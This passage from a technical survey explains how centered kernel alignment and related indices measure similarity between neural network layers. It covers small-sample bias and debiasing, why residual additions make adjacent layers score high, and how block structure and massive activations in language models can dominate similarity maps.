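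The distances between tokens do contain the information needed to match sublayers on the residual stream, although linear CKA did poorly there. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the inner product of two tokens with exp(−distance²/2σ²), a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the tokens move apart. RBF CKA matched 98.1% of the sublayers when σ was 0.4 times the median distance, the best result of any index, but only 76.2% when σ was 0.2 times the median. A plausible explanation for its advantage over linear CKA, which the paper does not test, is that neighbouring points on the stream share their directions of largest variance, which linear CKA weights most heavily, and differ in finer detail.

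Passing the test also doesn't show that an index accurately measures how much representations change between layers. The result depends only on which layer scores highest, so an index could pass even if all its scores were far too high.

### Why small samples raise the score

Ordinary CKA can be high for two layers that have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrates this by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with unrelated random matrices of 1,024 rows and 10 to 250,000 columns. The score rose steadily with the number of columns. Scores calculated from an approximation quoted in the paper are about 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. The score approaches 1 when both matrices have many more columns than rows.

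CKA can overstate the similarity between two layers because it multiplies their Gram matrices entry by entry. Each diagonal entry pairs a token with itself and is always positive, so the diagonals contribute a large positive amount even if the layers are unrelated.

How large this contribution is depends on the layer's effective dimension, or participation ratio:

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The effective dimension D equals d when d directions have equal variance, and is close to 1 when one direction holds nearly all the variance. In the shrinking example, D falls from 2 to 1.02, although the layer still has two directions. A transformer layer with 3,584 coordinates can therefore have a much smaller effective dimension.

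The chance level follows in three steps:

1. Let T be the average squared length of the centered vectors in the first layer. The n diagonal entries of its Gram matrix are then about T each. The other entries average zero, and their mean square is T²/D.
2. The squared norm of the Gram matrix is therefore about nT² + n²T²/D, or nT²(1 + n/D). The second layer has the same formula with its own average squared length S, assuming for simplicity that D is the same.
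3. If the layers are independent, the products of the off-diagonal entries cancel on average, and only the diagonal contributes to the numerator, with about nTS. Dividing by the two norms gives:

CKA ≈ nTS / (nTS(1 + n/D)) = D / (n + D)

The approximation assumes many independent rows and vectors of broadly similar length. Murphy and colleagues quote a formula that Age Smilde and co-authors derived for random matrices. When both matrices have D columns, it becomes D/(n + D + 1), which is nearly the same as D/(n + D). The table gives the chance level for several cases, calculated from D/(n + D).

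| Rows | D = 25 | D = 500 | D = 3,584 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 65,536 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

With 512 rows, whether a CKA of 0.88 between two layers of Qwen2.5-7B indicates similarity thus depends on the effective dimension, D. If D is 25, the layers are very similar, but if D were the full width of 3,584, unrelated layers would score as high.

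The bias also affects layers that are related, as two layers of the same transformer usually are. If their true CKA is c, adding the shared off-diagonal part to the numerator in step 3 changes the result to approximately c + (1 − c) × D/(n + D). The bias therefore closes the same fraction of the gap between the true score and 1, whatever the value of c. With 512 rows and a true value of 0.2, the ordinary score would be 0.24 if D is 25 and 0.90 if D is 3,584. A high bias thus compresses the scores in a similarity map into a narrow range near 1. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes a simulation by Smilde and co-authors in which the RV coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as two initially uncorrelated tables became increasingly correlated.

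In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this effect the width confounder, because wider models look more similar to each other at the same sample size. Width is constant within one transformer, but the effective dimension may vary with depth, so part of the contrast in a similarity map could come from differences in bias between layers.

Josse and Holmes also give an exact result that avoids the assumption about vector lengths. If X is kept fixed and the rows of Y are shuffled, the average CKA over all shuffles is √(βₓβᵧ)/(n − 1), where βₓ and βᵧ are the participation ratios computed from the two activation matrices. For the four-token rectangle, both ratios are 1.47, so the average is 0.49. The stretched rectangle's score of 0.47 is slightly below what randomly relabelled tokens would give on average, which is a good reason not to interpret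 CKA scores from four tokens.

### Removing the bias

The obvious fix for this bias is to set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. Smilde and co-authors did this in their modified RV coefficient. In their simulation, the modified coefficient ran from 0 to 1, while the original started at 0.85. A small bias remains because centering mixes each token's own value into all the other entries.

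The usual debiased CKA replaces HSIC with an unbiased estimator by Le Song and co-authors (2007), a different group from the Song and colleagues who studied CCA. Let kᵢ be the sum of row i of the first Gram matrix, leaving out its diagonal entry, and let lᵢ be the same for the second. Then:

HSIC₁ = [Σᵢ≠ⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two center the matrices without pairing any token with itself. Debiased CKA is the HSIC₁ between the two layers divided by the geometric mean of each layer's HSIC₁ with itself. It depends only on inner products between tokens, so rotation doesn't change it, as with ordinary CKA. Unrelated layers now score about 0, sometimes slightly below.

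Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures (720 in the fMRI part). They then shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and stayed the same for MEG, another kind of brain recording. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. For the correctly paired fMRI data, it was small but positive, and it recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas match early network layers.

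The HSIC₁ estimator also makes CKA practical for large samples. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced a version that processes the data in small batches, averages HSIC₁ over them and computes the ratio at the end. The study used batches of 256 images. The result converges to the value that a single batch of all the data would give. If the ordinary estimator were used instead, the result would depend on the batch size, and the chance level for 256 rows and an effective dimension of 3,584 would be 0.93 (calculated).

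Debiased CKA is still biased, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They propose instead a distance that can be estimated without bias, the squared difference between the two layers' centered similarity tables. But this distance depends on scale, so a layer that only doubled the length of every vector would count as a change. The bias left in debiased CKA is usually minor. In simulations and neural recordings, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found it much smaller than the error from recording too few neurons.

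The second error runs in the opposite direction, making debiased CKA too low when researchers record only some of the neurons in each of two brain areas. Applying Chun and colleagues' approximation to two perfectly aligned populations with an effective dimension of 300 gives a score of about 0.40 if researchers record 200 neurons from each. This error should not affect comparisons between transformer layers that use all d coordinates, but it could if someone samples a subset of coordinates to save memory.

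Debiasing probably leaves another problem in language models when a sample contains many near-copies, such as the same phrase in the same context. Pairing two near-copies is almost the same as pairing a row with itself, but HSIC₁ removes only the latter. Choosing varied texts should reduce the effect.

Shuffling offers a separate check. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased CKA scores of at most 0.00054 after shuffling, using 25,000 samples and layers with 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to correct any similarity index, including CCA. They compute the index for many random shuffles, set a threshold that unrelated data would seldom exceed, and rescale the scores so the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1.

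Researchers often compare two models by the highest score among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so their highest score is larger by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this with the same method, by also taking the highest score in each shuffle. They used both corrections to test the claim that neural networks converge on a common representation as they grow. The apparent convergence in CKA and similar indices largely disappeared, while agreement about which examples are nearest neighbours remained.

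### Which CKA?

The twelve versions that Cloos and colleagues found in published code differ in three choices:

- *The kernel* may be linear or RBF.
- *The HSIC estimator* may be the ordinary one, the unbiased HSIC₁, or one by Richard Lange and co-authors that centers the Gram matrices first and then drops the diagonal. The bias of the ordinary estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that of Lange's in proportion to 1/n².
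- *The scoring* may be the cosine itself or its angle. A CKA of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 0.45 radians, and identical layers have an angle of 0, so a low number here means high similarity.

The cosine and the angle can easily be converted into each other. The other two choices can change which pairs of layers look most alike. Cloos and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to random datasets of 40 examples and 20 features, then compared each noisy copy with the original. No single conversion turned the scores of one version into those of another. With only 40 examples, the ordinary estimator's chance level can be calculated to reach 0.33 if all 20 features vary equally, so a large disagreement between estimators is unsurprising.

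The choice of kernel may matter less when samples are large and varied. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found similar trends with linear and RBF kernels. A varied subset of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA between two models on a dataset the size of ImageNet. That result concerns the final representations of different image models and may not extend to neighbouring layers of a transformer. In the transformer encoders tested by Kornblith and colleagues, changing from a linear kernel to an RBF kernel raised the share of correctly matched sublayers from 73.6% to 98.1%.

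## The first similarity maps of transformers, 2019 to 2021

Kornblith and colleagues used transformers mainly to test their indices, but four studies from the next two years used the indices to study transformers themselves. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) measured the change between neighbouring layers of small encoders with different training objectives. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) drew similarity maps of ten pretrained language models, eight of them transformers. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) mapped language encoders after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to one task. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner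 and colleagues, 2021) compared image transformers with convolutional networks.

| Study | Models | Rows compared | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Encoders with 6 layers and 512 coordinates | Over 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences | PWCCA |
| Wu and colleagues | Versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet | Words of the Penn Treebank development set | CKA, SVCCA, PWCCA and others |
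| Phang and colleagues | RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA | One classification token per validation example, on twelve tasks | CKA |
| Raghu and colleagues | Vision transformers (ViT) and residual networks (ResNet) | 10,240 images in batches of 1,024, repeated 20 times | Debiased CKA |

### Similar neighbours and less similar distant layers

Wu and colleagues' maps show that adjacent layers are more alike than distant ones. The researchers also compared the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT and found that layers at the same relative depth were the most similar, so the middle of one model resembled the middle of the other. They got nearly the same maps when they repeated the analysis on a second collection of English text.

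Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in ALBERT before fine-tuning. They gave it examples from RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the classification token's vectors across layers. Similarity was high between adjacent layers and fell gradually as the distance between layers grew.

In image transformers, the similarity extends much further. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest and highest layers of a ViT resemble each other far more than those of a ResNet, whose map divides into separate stages. The ViT maps also have a fine grid pattern, probably because they mix different measuring points. The researchers recorded normalization layers and hidden activations inside feed-forward sublayers as well as the outputs of whole blocks.

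The similarity between distant ViT layers is unlikely to be a small-sample effect. The researchers approximated the unbiased HSIC estimator, and reducing the batches to 128 images or the total to 2,560 made no noticeable difference. Phang and colleagues instead used the ordinary estimator, which raises scores when there are few examples. With 300 validation examples, the chance level would be 0.08 for an effective dimension of 25 and 0.63 for one of 500. This bias could make all the layers look somewhat more alike, but it would not by itself explain why similarity falls with distance.

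Wu and colleagues also compared individual neurons. For each neuron in one layer, they found the neuron in another layer whose values correlated with it most strongly, and averaged these correlations. The average was high between layers of the same model and low between different models, even where the models were fairly similar by CKA. This makes sense if layers of one model share coordinates and separate models don't. A rotation that mixed many coordinates would generally lower this score, but reordering the coordinates would not, because the best match can come from any position.

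*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) compares each coordinate's activation with that of the same coordinate in the next layer, and reports that the two are highly correlated. The measurements use the last token of 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose representations have 4,096 coordinates. The high similarity between adjacent layers in this model therefore doesn't depend on using an index that ignores rotation.

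### Which layers change the representation most

How much representations change between neighbouring layers depends on the training objective. Voita and colleagues isolated this effect by using the same architecture, training data and initial weights for three kinds of model: the encoder of a translation system; a left-to-right language model, which predicts the next token; and a masked language model, which reconstructs hidden or replaced tokens from the context on both sides.

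The PWCCA distance between consecutive layers fell steadily from bottom to top in the translation encoder, but not in the two language models. These patterns held across two language pairs, several dataset sizes and different random initializations. Chance correlations should also be small, because there were more than 100,000 tokens and only 512 coordinates. The mean squared canonical correlation of unrelated layers would be about 0.005.

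PWCCA measures how much a representation changes, but not whether it gains or loses information. Voita and colleagues therefore measured how much each layer reveals about the input token:

1. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces.
2. At each layer, they grouped the resulting vectors into 10,000 clusters.
3. They estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and its token, which is high if knowing the cluster makes the token easy to guess.

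The left-to-right language model gradually lost information about the input token, and the translation encoder lost less. In the masked language model, the information first fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first absorbs the context and then reconstructs the token. In a separate test, they looked at which vectors were nearest to those of a given word at each layer. The share belonging to the same word followed a very similar curve, which supports their interpretation.

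This evidence for stages comes mainly from the mutual information and nearest-neighbour tests. The uneven PWCCA distances are consistent with stages, but they could also arise if some layers made larger changes without having a distinct role. The study also compares only consecutive layers, so its PWCCA results don't show how quickly similarity falls as layers get further apart.

An average over all tokens can hide large differences between them. In the translation encoder and the left-to-right model, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones, although the difference shrank towards the top layers of the left-to-right model. In the masked model, rare tokens changed more during reconstruction.

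Raghu and colleagues found an even clearer split in a ViT. This model divides an image into patches, turns each patch into a token, and adds a classification token whose final vector it uses to predict the image's label. For each token, they divided the length of the incoming vector by the length of the update a sublayer added to it. A high ratio means that the incoming vector makes up most of the result.

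In the first half of the network, this ratio was high for the classification token and lower for the patch tokens, and in the second half the pattern reversed. The patches therefore changed mostly in the early layers and the classification token mostly in the later ones. A map based only on the classification token could place the largest change much later than a map of the same model based on the patches.

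### Two clusters after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can replace the gradual decline in similarity with a sharp boundary. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned each of their three encoders on twelve language tasks, for up to 10,000 steps per task. In nearly every RoBERTa and ALBERT model, the layers formed two clusters, with high scores within each cluster and low scores between them. In ALBERT fine-tuned on RTE, the early cluster covered about the first 10 layers and the late one about the last 14.

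After fine-tuning, the early layers still resembled those of the original model. The late layers resembled none of the original layers, but they resembled the late layers of a second model fine-tuned on the same task with a different random seed. This is good evidence that fine-tuning creates a representation specific to the task. However, both runs started from the same pretrained weights, which probably helped them reach similar representations.

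Wu and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning changes the top layers of BERT and XLNet much more than the bottom ones. They then tested whether the bottom layers needed to change by freezing them, which keeps their weights fixed during fine-tuning. Freezing BERT's bottom six layers changed its scores on four tasks by between −0.29 and +0.57 percentage points. Freezing the top six lowered every score, by between 0.39 and 1.52 points. These differences in performance are small, but they support the CKA result.

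ELECTRA showed only faint clusters, and only on a few tasks. Phang and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may be responsible, because ELECTRA learns to detect replaced tokens while RoBERTa and ALBERT learn to predict missing ones. They did not test this by training otherwise identical models on the two objectives.

Linear CKA may also overstate how alike the layers in the late cluster are. On a task with two possible answers, fine-tuning could separate the classification token's vectors by answer along a single direction. This direction would then dominate linear CKA, and any two layers that order the examples similarly along it would score near 1. A dominant direction also explains some of the blocks seen in convolutional networks. Phang and colleagues did not measure how much of the variance lay along the leading direction, but they followed up on the similarity of the late layers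 by discarding some of them.

### Why adjacent layers score high

A transformer layer adds its update to its input vector, so some similarity between adjacent layers is almost inevitable. Let X be the centered activation matrix before the layer, and let S be the centered matrix of the layer's updates. The centered activation matrix after the layer is then Y = X + S.

The following derivation gives the CKA between X and Y if the update is unrelated to the existing representation. The result is a simplified baseline, not a measurement of a trained model.

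1. Assume that S is uncorrelated with X. With enough tokens, SᵀX is negligible compared with XᵀX, so YᵀX ≈ XᵀX.
2. Assume that S has the same covariance shape as X, meaning that it varies along the same directions in the same proportions. Then SᵀS ≈ r²XᵀX, where r is the typical length of the update divided by the typical length of the centered vector it is added to.
3. The cross terms in YᵀY also vanish, which leaves YᵀY ≈ XᵀX + SᵀS ≈ (1 + r²)XᵀX.
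4. Putting these results into the CKA formula gives:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) ≈ ‖XᵀX‖² / ((1 + r²)‖XᵀX‖²) = 1/(1 + r²)

If r is 0.3, the layer has added an update almost a third as long as the original vector, with completely unrelated content. The CKA score is still about 0.92, which would be read as meaning that the two representations are very similar.

Now suppose that k layers each add an update of this size, and that the updates are also unrelated to one another. Their variances add up to kr² times the original variance, so the score between the first and last representation is:

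CKA ≈ 1/(1 + kr²)

| Size of each update, r | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The result is a bright diagonal, with similarity declining gradually with distance, although every layer does the same thing. CCA produces the same pattern. Under these assumptions, all the canonical correlations after k layers equal 1/√(1 + kr²), so when r is 0.3, their mean is 0.96 after one layer and 0.73 after ten. PWCCA gives the same values because weighting has no effect when all the correlations are equal.

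Adding updates to the residual stream can by itself make the later layers look like a cluster. If the updates keep the same absolute size, the stream grows, and each new update changes it proportionally less. The CKA between layers i and i + k is then (1 + ir²)/(1 + (i + k)r²), where r is the size of each update relative to the first layer. With r still at 0.3, layers 0 and 10 score 0.53, while layers 20 and 30 score 0.76. The map is therefore brighter among the later layers, but it has no sharp boundary.

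The position of the normalization step changes this prediction. Early transformers normalized the stream between additions, as noted in *A Shallow Perspective on Deep Neural Nets*, a page on a personal site. If normalization restores the stream's original size after every layer, an update of constant absolute size always has the same relative size. CKA then falls to 1/(1 + r²)ᵏ after k layers, or 0.42 after ten, wherever in the network the count starts. This is an approximation, because real normalization treats each token separately and applies learned scales to the coordinates.

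Voita and colleagues followed this early design. Under the simplified model, the PWCCA distance between consecutive layers would stay the same if every update were the same size. In their translation encoder, the distance fell steadily from lower to upper layers, which suggests that the upper layers make relatively smaller updates, or updates more closely related to the existing representation.

### Updates with a different shape

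The assumption that the update has the same covariance shape as the stream matters a great deal. Suppose the original representation has 100 directions of equal variance and r is again 0.3, but the update can be distributed differently:

| Where the unrelated update falls | CKA after one layer |
|---|---|
| Equally across 100 new directions | 0.996 |
| Equally across the original 100 directions | 0.92 |
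| Entirely along one original direction | 0.71 |

All three updates have the same total variance. CKA is nearly 1 in the first case because the new directions leave the large original ones intact, and much lower in the last because the update makes one direction dominate the variance. A score of 0.92 between adjacent layers therefore doesn't show how large the update was.

Real updates are also rarely unrelated to the stream, since each layer computes them from it. A more general approximation drops both assumptions but requires the update to be small. Adding S changes the Gram matrix from XXᵀ to:

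YYᵀ = XXᵀ + (XSᵀ + SXᵀ) + SSᵀ

For a small update, the middle term usually accounts for most of the change. Let q be its Frobenius norm divided by that of XXᵀ, and let ψ be the angle between the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. Expanding the CKA formula then gives:

1 − CKA ≈ ½q² sin²ψ

If the layer only lengthens every vector by the same percentage, the middle term points in the same direction as XXᵀ, so the angle ψ is 0 and CKA stays at 1. A pure rotation also leaves CKA at 1, because XSᵀ + SXᵀ and SSᵀ cancel. The unrelated update in the earlier derivation has q² = 2r² and ψ = 90°, so the approximation gives 1 − CKA ≈ r², which agrees with CKA = 1/(1 + r²) when r is small.

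This expansion works well only for nearby layers. When r is 0.3, it predicts a CKA of 0.91 after one layer, close to the baseline value of 0.92. After ten layers, it predicts 0.10 instead of 0.53, because the combined update is no longer small.

### Does the explanation fit the maps?

To test the role of addition directly, Raghu and colleagues trained several ViTs, each without the skip connections in one block, so that the block's output replaced the old representation instead of being added to it. In the notation above, Y was S rather than X + S. Each model's map split in two at that block, with very little similarity between the layers before it and those after it.

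Removing the skip connections from a middle block of a ViT split its similarity map, which is strong evidence that these connections produce most of the similarity across the model. The altered block did not learn to copy its input during training, which would have kept the map intact. Performance fell by 4%, so a ViT can still work fairly well without the uniform similarity seen in the standard model.

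ResNets also have skip connections, yet their maps show stages. Their skip connections carry much less of the signal than a ViT's. Raghu and colleagues found that the ratio of the old vector's length to the update's length was lower in a ResNet than in a ViT throughout the network. A lower ratio means a larger r and a faster decline in similarity. ResNets also change their spatial resolution and number of channels between stages, which the simple model of repeated addition leaves out.

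Untrained transformers provide another check because they cannot have learned any stages. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and XLNet models with random weights and found high similarity between their layers too. They suggest that these models may pass information from bottom to top without processing it meaningfully. They also found that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained ones, as one would expect if the untrained models largely preserve their input.

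ALBERT, a trained model, uses the same weights at every layer, so the gradual decline in similarity that Phang and colleagues observed in it before fine-tuning cannot come from layers having learned different functions. But shared weights don't rule out stages, because the same function can have different effects as its input changes. After fine-tuning, ALBERT's map showed two clusters even though its layers still shared weights.

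A sharp boundary like this is harder to explain by plain addition. In the baseline model, a CKA of 0.2 between adjacent layers requires r = 2, an update twice as long as the vector it is added to. If the update is shorter than that, it must change which directions hold most of the variance. Either way, something unusual happens at that layer, but the score can't distinguish a change to all the tokens from a change to only a few.

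A smooth decay in similarity between layers is not by itself evidence of learned stages, because layers that keep adding unrelated updates of similar size produce it without any division of labour. It isn't evidence against them either, since a model could gain and lose specific information, as the masked language model did, while its overall similarity falls gradually. It would be more informative to measure the size and covariance of each layer's updates, calculate how similarity would decline if such updates were unrelated, and look for departures from that decline.

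## Block structure and the few inputs behind it, 2020 to 2026

Repeated addition explains a gradual decline in similarity, but not a bright square with sharp edges. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found this pattern in image classifiers in 2020, named it the block structure, and traced it to a single direction in the activations. In 2022, the same three researchers traced that direction to a small group of images. Some tokens in language models could have the same effect.

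### Blocks in wide and deep networks

The 2020 study mapped the similarity between layers in residual networks with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width, with ten copies of each trained on CIFAR-10. The maps of small networks showed a checkerboard pattern, because points just after a skip connection resemble one another more than they resemble points between connections. In deeper or wider networks, a large bright square appeared, mostly in the last two of the three stages. Its size and position varied with the random initialization, but it appeared in every run the researchers show.

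The researchers concluded that blocks arise when a network's capacity is large relative to its training data, so the number of parameters alone does not determine whether a network has one. When they trained the smaller networks on only part of the data, blocks appeared in those networks too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, a network needed more layers to show a block.

Wide networks trained without skip connections also had blocks, so blocks don't depend on those connections. The layers inside a block still applied nonlinear functions rather than simply copying their input, since about the same share of their units was switched off as elsewhere in the network.

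*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* reports that the first principal component held most of the variance in layers inside a block, but only a small share in networks without one. Inside a block, this component also stayed nearly the same from layer to layer, so a map of the squared cosines between first components looked much like the CKA map. Subtracting the first component from every layer nearly erased the block but hardly changed the maps of small networks, so the subtraction doesn't destroy similarity in general.

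### How one component can decide the score

CKA weights the squared correlation between each pair of principal components, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. Suppose two layers share one component that holds 95% of the variance in each, and the other 5% is spread evenly over 50 directions that are unrelated between the layers.

1. Each of the 50 small directions holds 0.05/50 = 0.001 of the variance.
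2. Only the shared component contributes to the numerator, which is 0.95² = 0.9025.
3. The sum of squared variances is the same in both layers, so the denominator is 0.9025 + 50 × 0.001² = 0.90255.
4. CKA is 0.9025/0.90255, or about 0.9999.

Without the shared component, CKA is 0. The mean canonical correlation of the full layers is 1/51, or 0.02, because CCA counts all 51 directions equally.

The component doesn't need to hold 95% of the variance. If its share is p and the rest is spread over m unrelated directions, then:

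CKA = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/m)

| Share of the common component | Rest spread over 50 directions | Rest spread over 500 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.86 |

A component with a tenth of the variance can thus produce a similarity score of 0.86 between layers that otherwise have nothing in common. The score depends on how large the component is compared with each of the other directions, not on whether it accounts for most of the variance.

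CKA can also understate similarity. If the two layers share all 50 small directions but have unrelated large ones, CKA is about 0.00006. This probably explains a puzzling result of the 2020 study, in which networks trained from different random starts resembled one another outside their blocks, but their blocks were highly dissimilar. A low score between two blocks could come from a single direction, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the representation.

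### The images behind the component

A component that appears in every run but differs between runs could be a meaningful feature or an accident of training. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each test image's activations extended along the component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant datapoints were the same images throughout a block.

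The dominant images within each network also looked alike. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they had blue backgrounds. In a second network that differed only in its random initialization, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of tissue scans, they had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

The researchers confirmed the role of color with artificial images. They filled a whole image with the color of a dominant image's top left pixel. Solid blue produced larger activations in the first network than the original images did, while solid white produced much smaller ones. The second network showed the opposite pattern. Other colors, such as green, had little effect on either.

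Nguyen and colleagues removed the block by leaving the dominant images out of the comparison. Dropping the 10% most dominant images was enough in all three runs they examined, and dropping 1% was enough in one. This is stronger evidence than subtracting the component, because subtraction alters the representation of every image, while dropping some images leaves the activations for the rest unchanged.

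For the same reason, a similarity map depends on the test images as well as the network. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still showed blocks when the researchers computed the maps from corrupted CIFAR-10 images or from CIFAR-100 images, which come from a similar source. The maps looked very different when computed from tissue scans.

### Training choices that weaken the block

The outline of a block forms early in training. In one 110-layer network, the first component explained most of the variance after about 30 steps, and the map changed little after epoch 20 of 300. The dominant images kept changing long after that, so two checkpoints can have nearly identical maps but very different representations.

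Nguyen and colleagues tried several ways of preventing blocks:

- *Color augmentation*, which randomly alters the colors of training images, reduced them.
- *Starting from a pretrained network* or *using small training batches* also reduced them, but the largest networks still had visible blocks.
- *Shake-Shake regularization*, which combines parallel branches of a network at random, eliminated them at every size tested.
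- *A penalty on the first principal component*, applied when its share of a layer's variance exceeded 20%, eliminated them too.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 164-layer network scored 94.5% with the penalty and 94.4% without it. On CIFAR-100, a 218-layer network scored 75.1% with it and 74.1% without it. These networks therefore didn't need a dominant component to perform well. Removing that component may not have caused the small gains, because, as the researchers point out, the penalty may also affect training in other ways.

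### Moving a few points

If a few images can create a high score, moving a few points should also be able to lower it. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) cites Davari and colleagues (2023) as showing that adding a few extreme outliers can make two perfectly aligned representations appear misaligned.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for CKA. Suppose one representation has 1,000 points with a typical length of 1 and variance spread equally over 50 directions. The second representation is a copy of the first, except that one point has moved along a new direction perpendicular to the original 50.

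| Distance the point moves | CKA between original and copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

The other 999 points haven't moved. The network's output also stays the same for all 1,000 points if the next step is a linear classifier whose weights are perpendicular to the new direction. In a real transformer, such a change would usually affect the output, because the model normalizes each vector before using it, and one huge coordinate then shrinks all the others.

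Soares and colleagues propose indices that limit this effect. Their Triplet Similarity Index takes three points at a time and records whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the share of triplets with the same result in both representations. Unrelated representations score about 0.5, and rotating a representation does not change the score. A single outlier among 1,000 points appears in only 0.3% of the triplets, so it can change the score by at most 0.003, no matter how far away it lies. But the index misses any change, however large, that preserves the order of distances.

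### Massive activations in language models

Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small image datasets and left open whether their findings extend to language models. Their account of when blocks arise may not apply there, because language models train on enormous amounts of text. But language models also have dominant inputs, produced by a different mechanism.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest has a magnitude of about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

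A model's massive activations always occur in the same few coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only on the first token. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B also have them on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

The extreme values appear suddenly and then hardly change. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they emerge in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens. Unusually large weights in the second layer's feed-forward sublayer produce the values and add them to the residual stream. The middle layers leave them in place, and the last few gradually cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

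The model's accuracy depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Accuracy was 68.94% when they instead replaced each activation with its average over 100 texts. The massive activations attract most of the attention from other tokens, and the attention sublayers use them to add a nearly constant vector to their output.

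### What massive activations should do to a CKA map

Suppose one token vector in every n is R times as long as the others, and these long vectors all point in the same direction. If the remaining vectors have a mean near zero, the first principal component accounts for about R²/(R² + n) of the variance.

| Relative length, R | One in 128 tokens | One in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2% |
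| 100 | 99% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.6% |

For LLaMA2-7B, R is probably around 100. The two largest activations give the first token's vector a length of about 3,000. A vector with 4,096 coordinates of the median size would have a length of 13, but real vectors are longer because some coordinates are far above the median. Longer texts lower the share, but adding more texts doesn't, because each text brings its own first token.

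With texts of 128 tokens, linear CKA computed on individual tokens should therefore show one block covering almost all of LLaMA2-7B, from layer 2 to about layer 30. Scores inside the block would be close to 1 however much the representations of the other 127 tokens in each text changed.

The map should also show a sharp boundary at layer 2. Suppose the layers before it have 100 directions of equal variance, and layer 2 changes only the first token, whose vector becomes 100 times longer than the others. CKA across the boundary would be about 0.001 if the earlier layers didn't already separate first tokens from the rest, and at most about 0.1 if they did. A reader of the map would wrongly conclude that layer 2 transforms the whole representation.

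These are predictions from the formula, since Sun and colleagues did not compute CKA. One of their experiments suggests a good test. They trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, which gave each head something to attend to besides the tokens. This model performed as well as the standard one but had no massive activations. If massive activations cause the blocks, this model's similarity map should lack the block that appears in the standard model's map.

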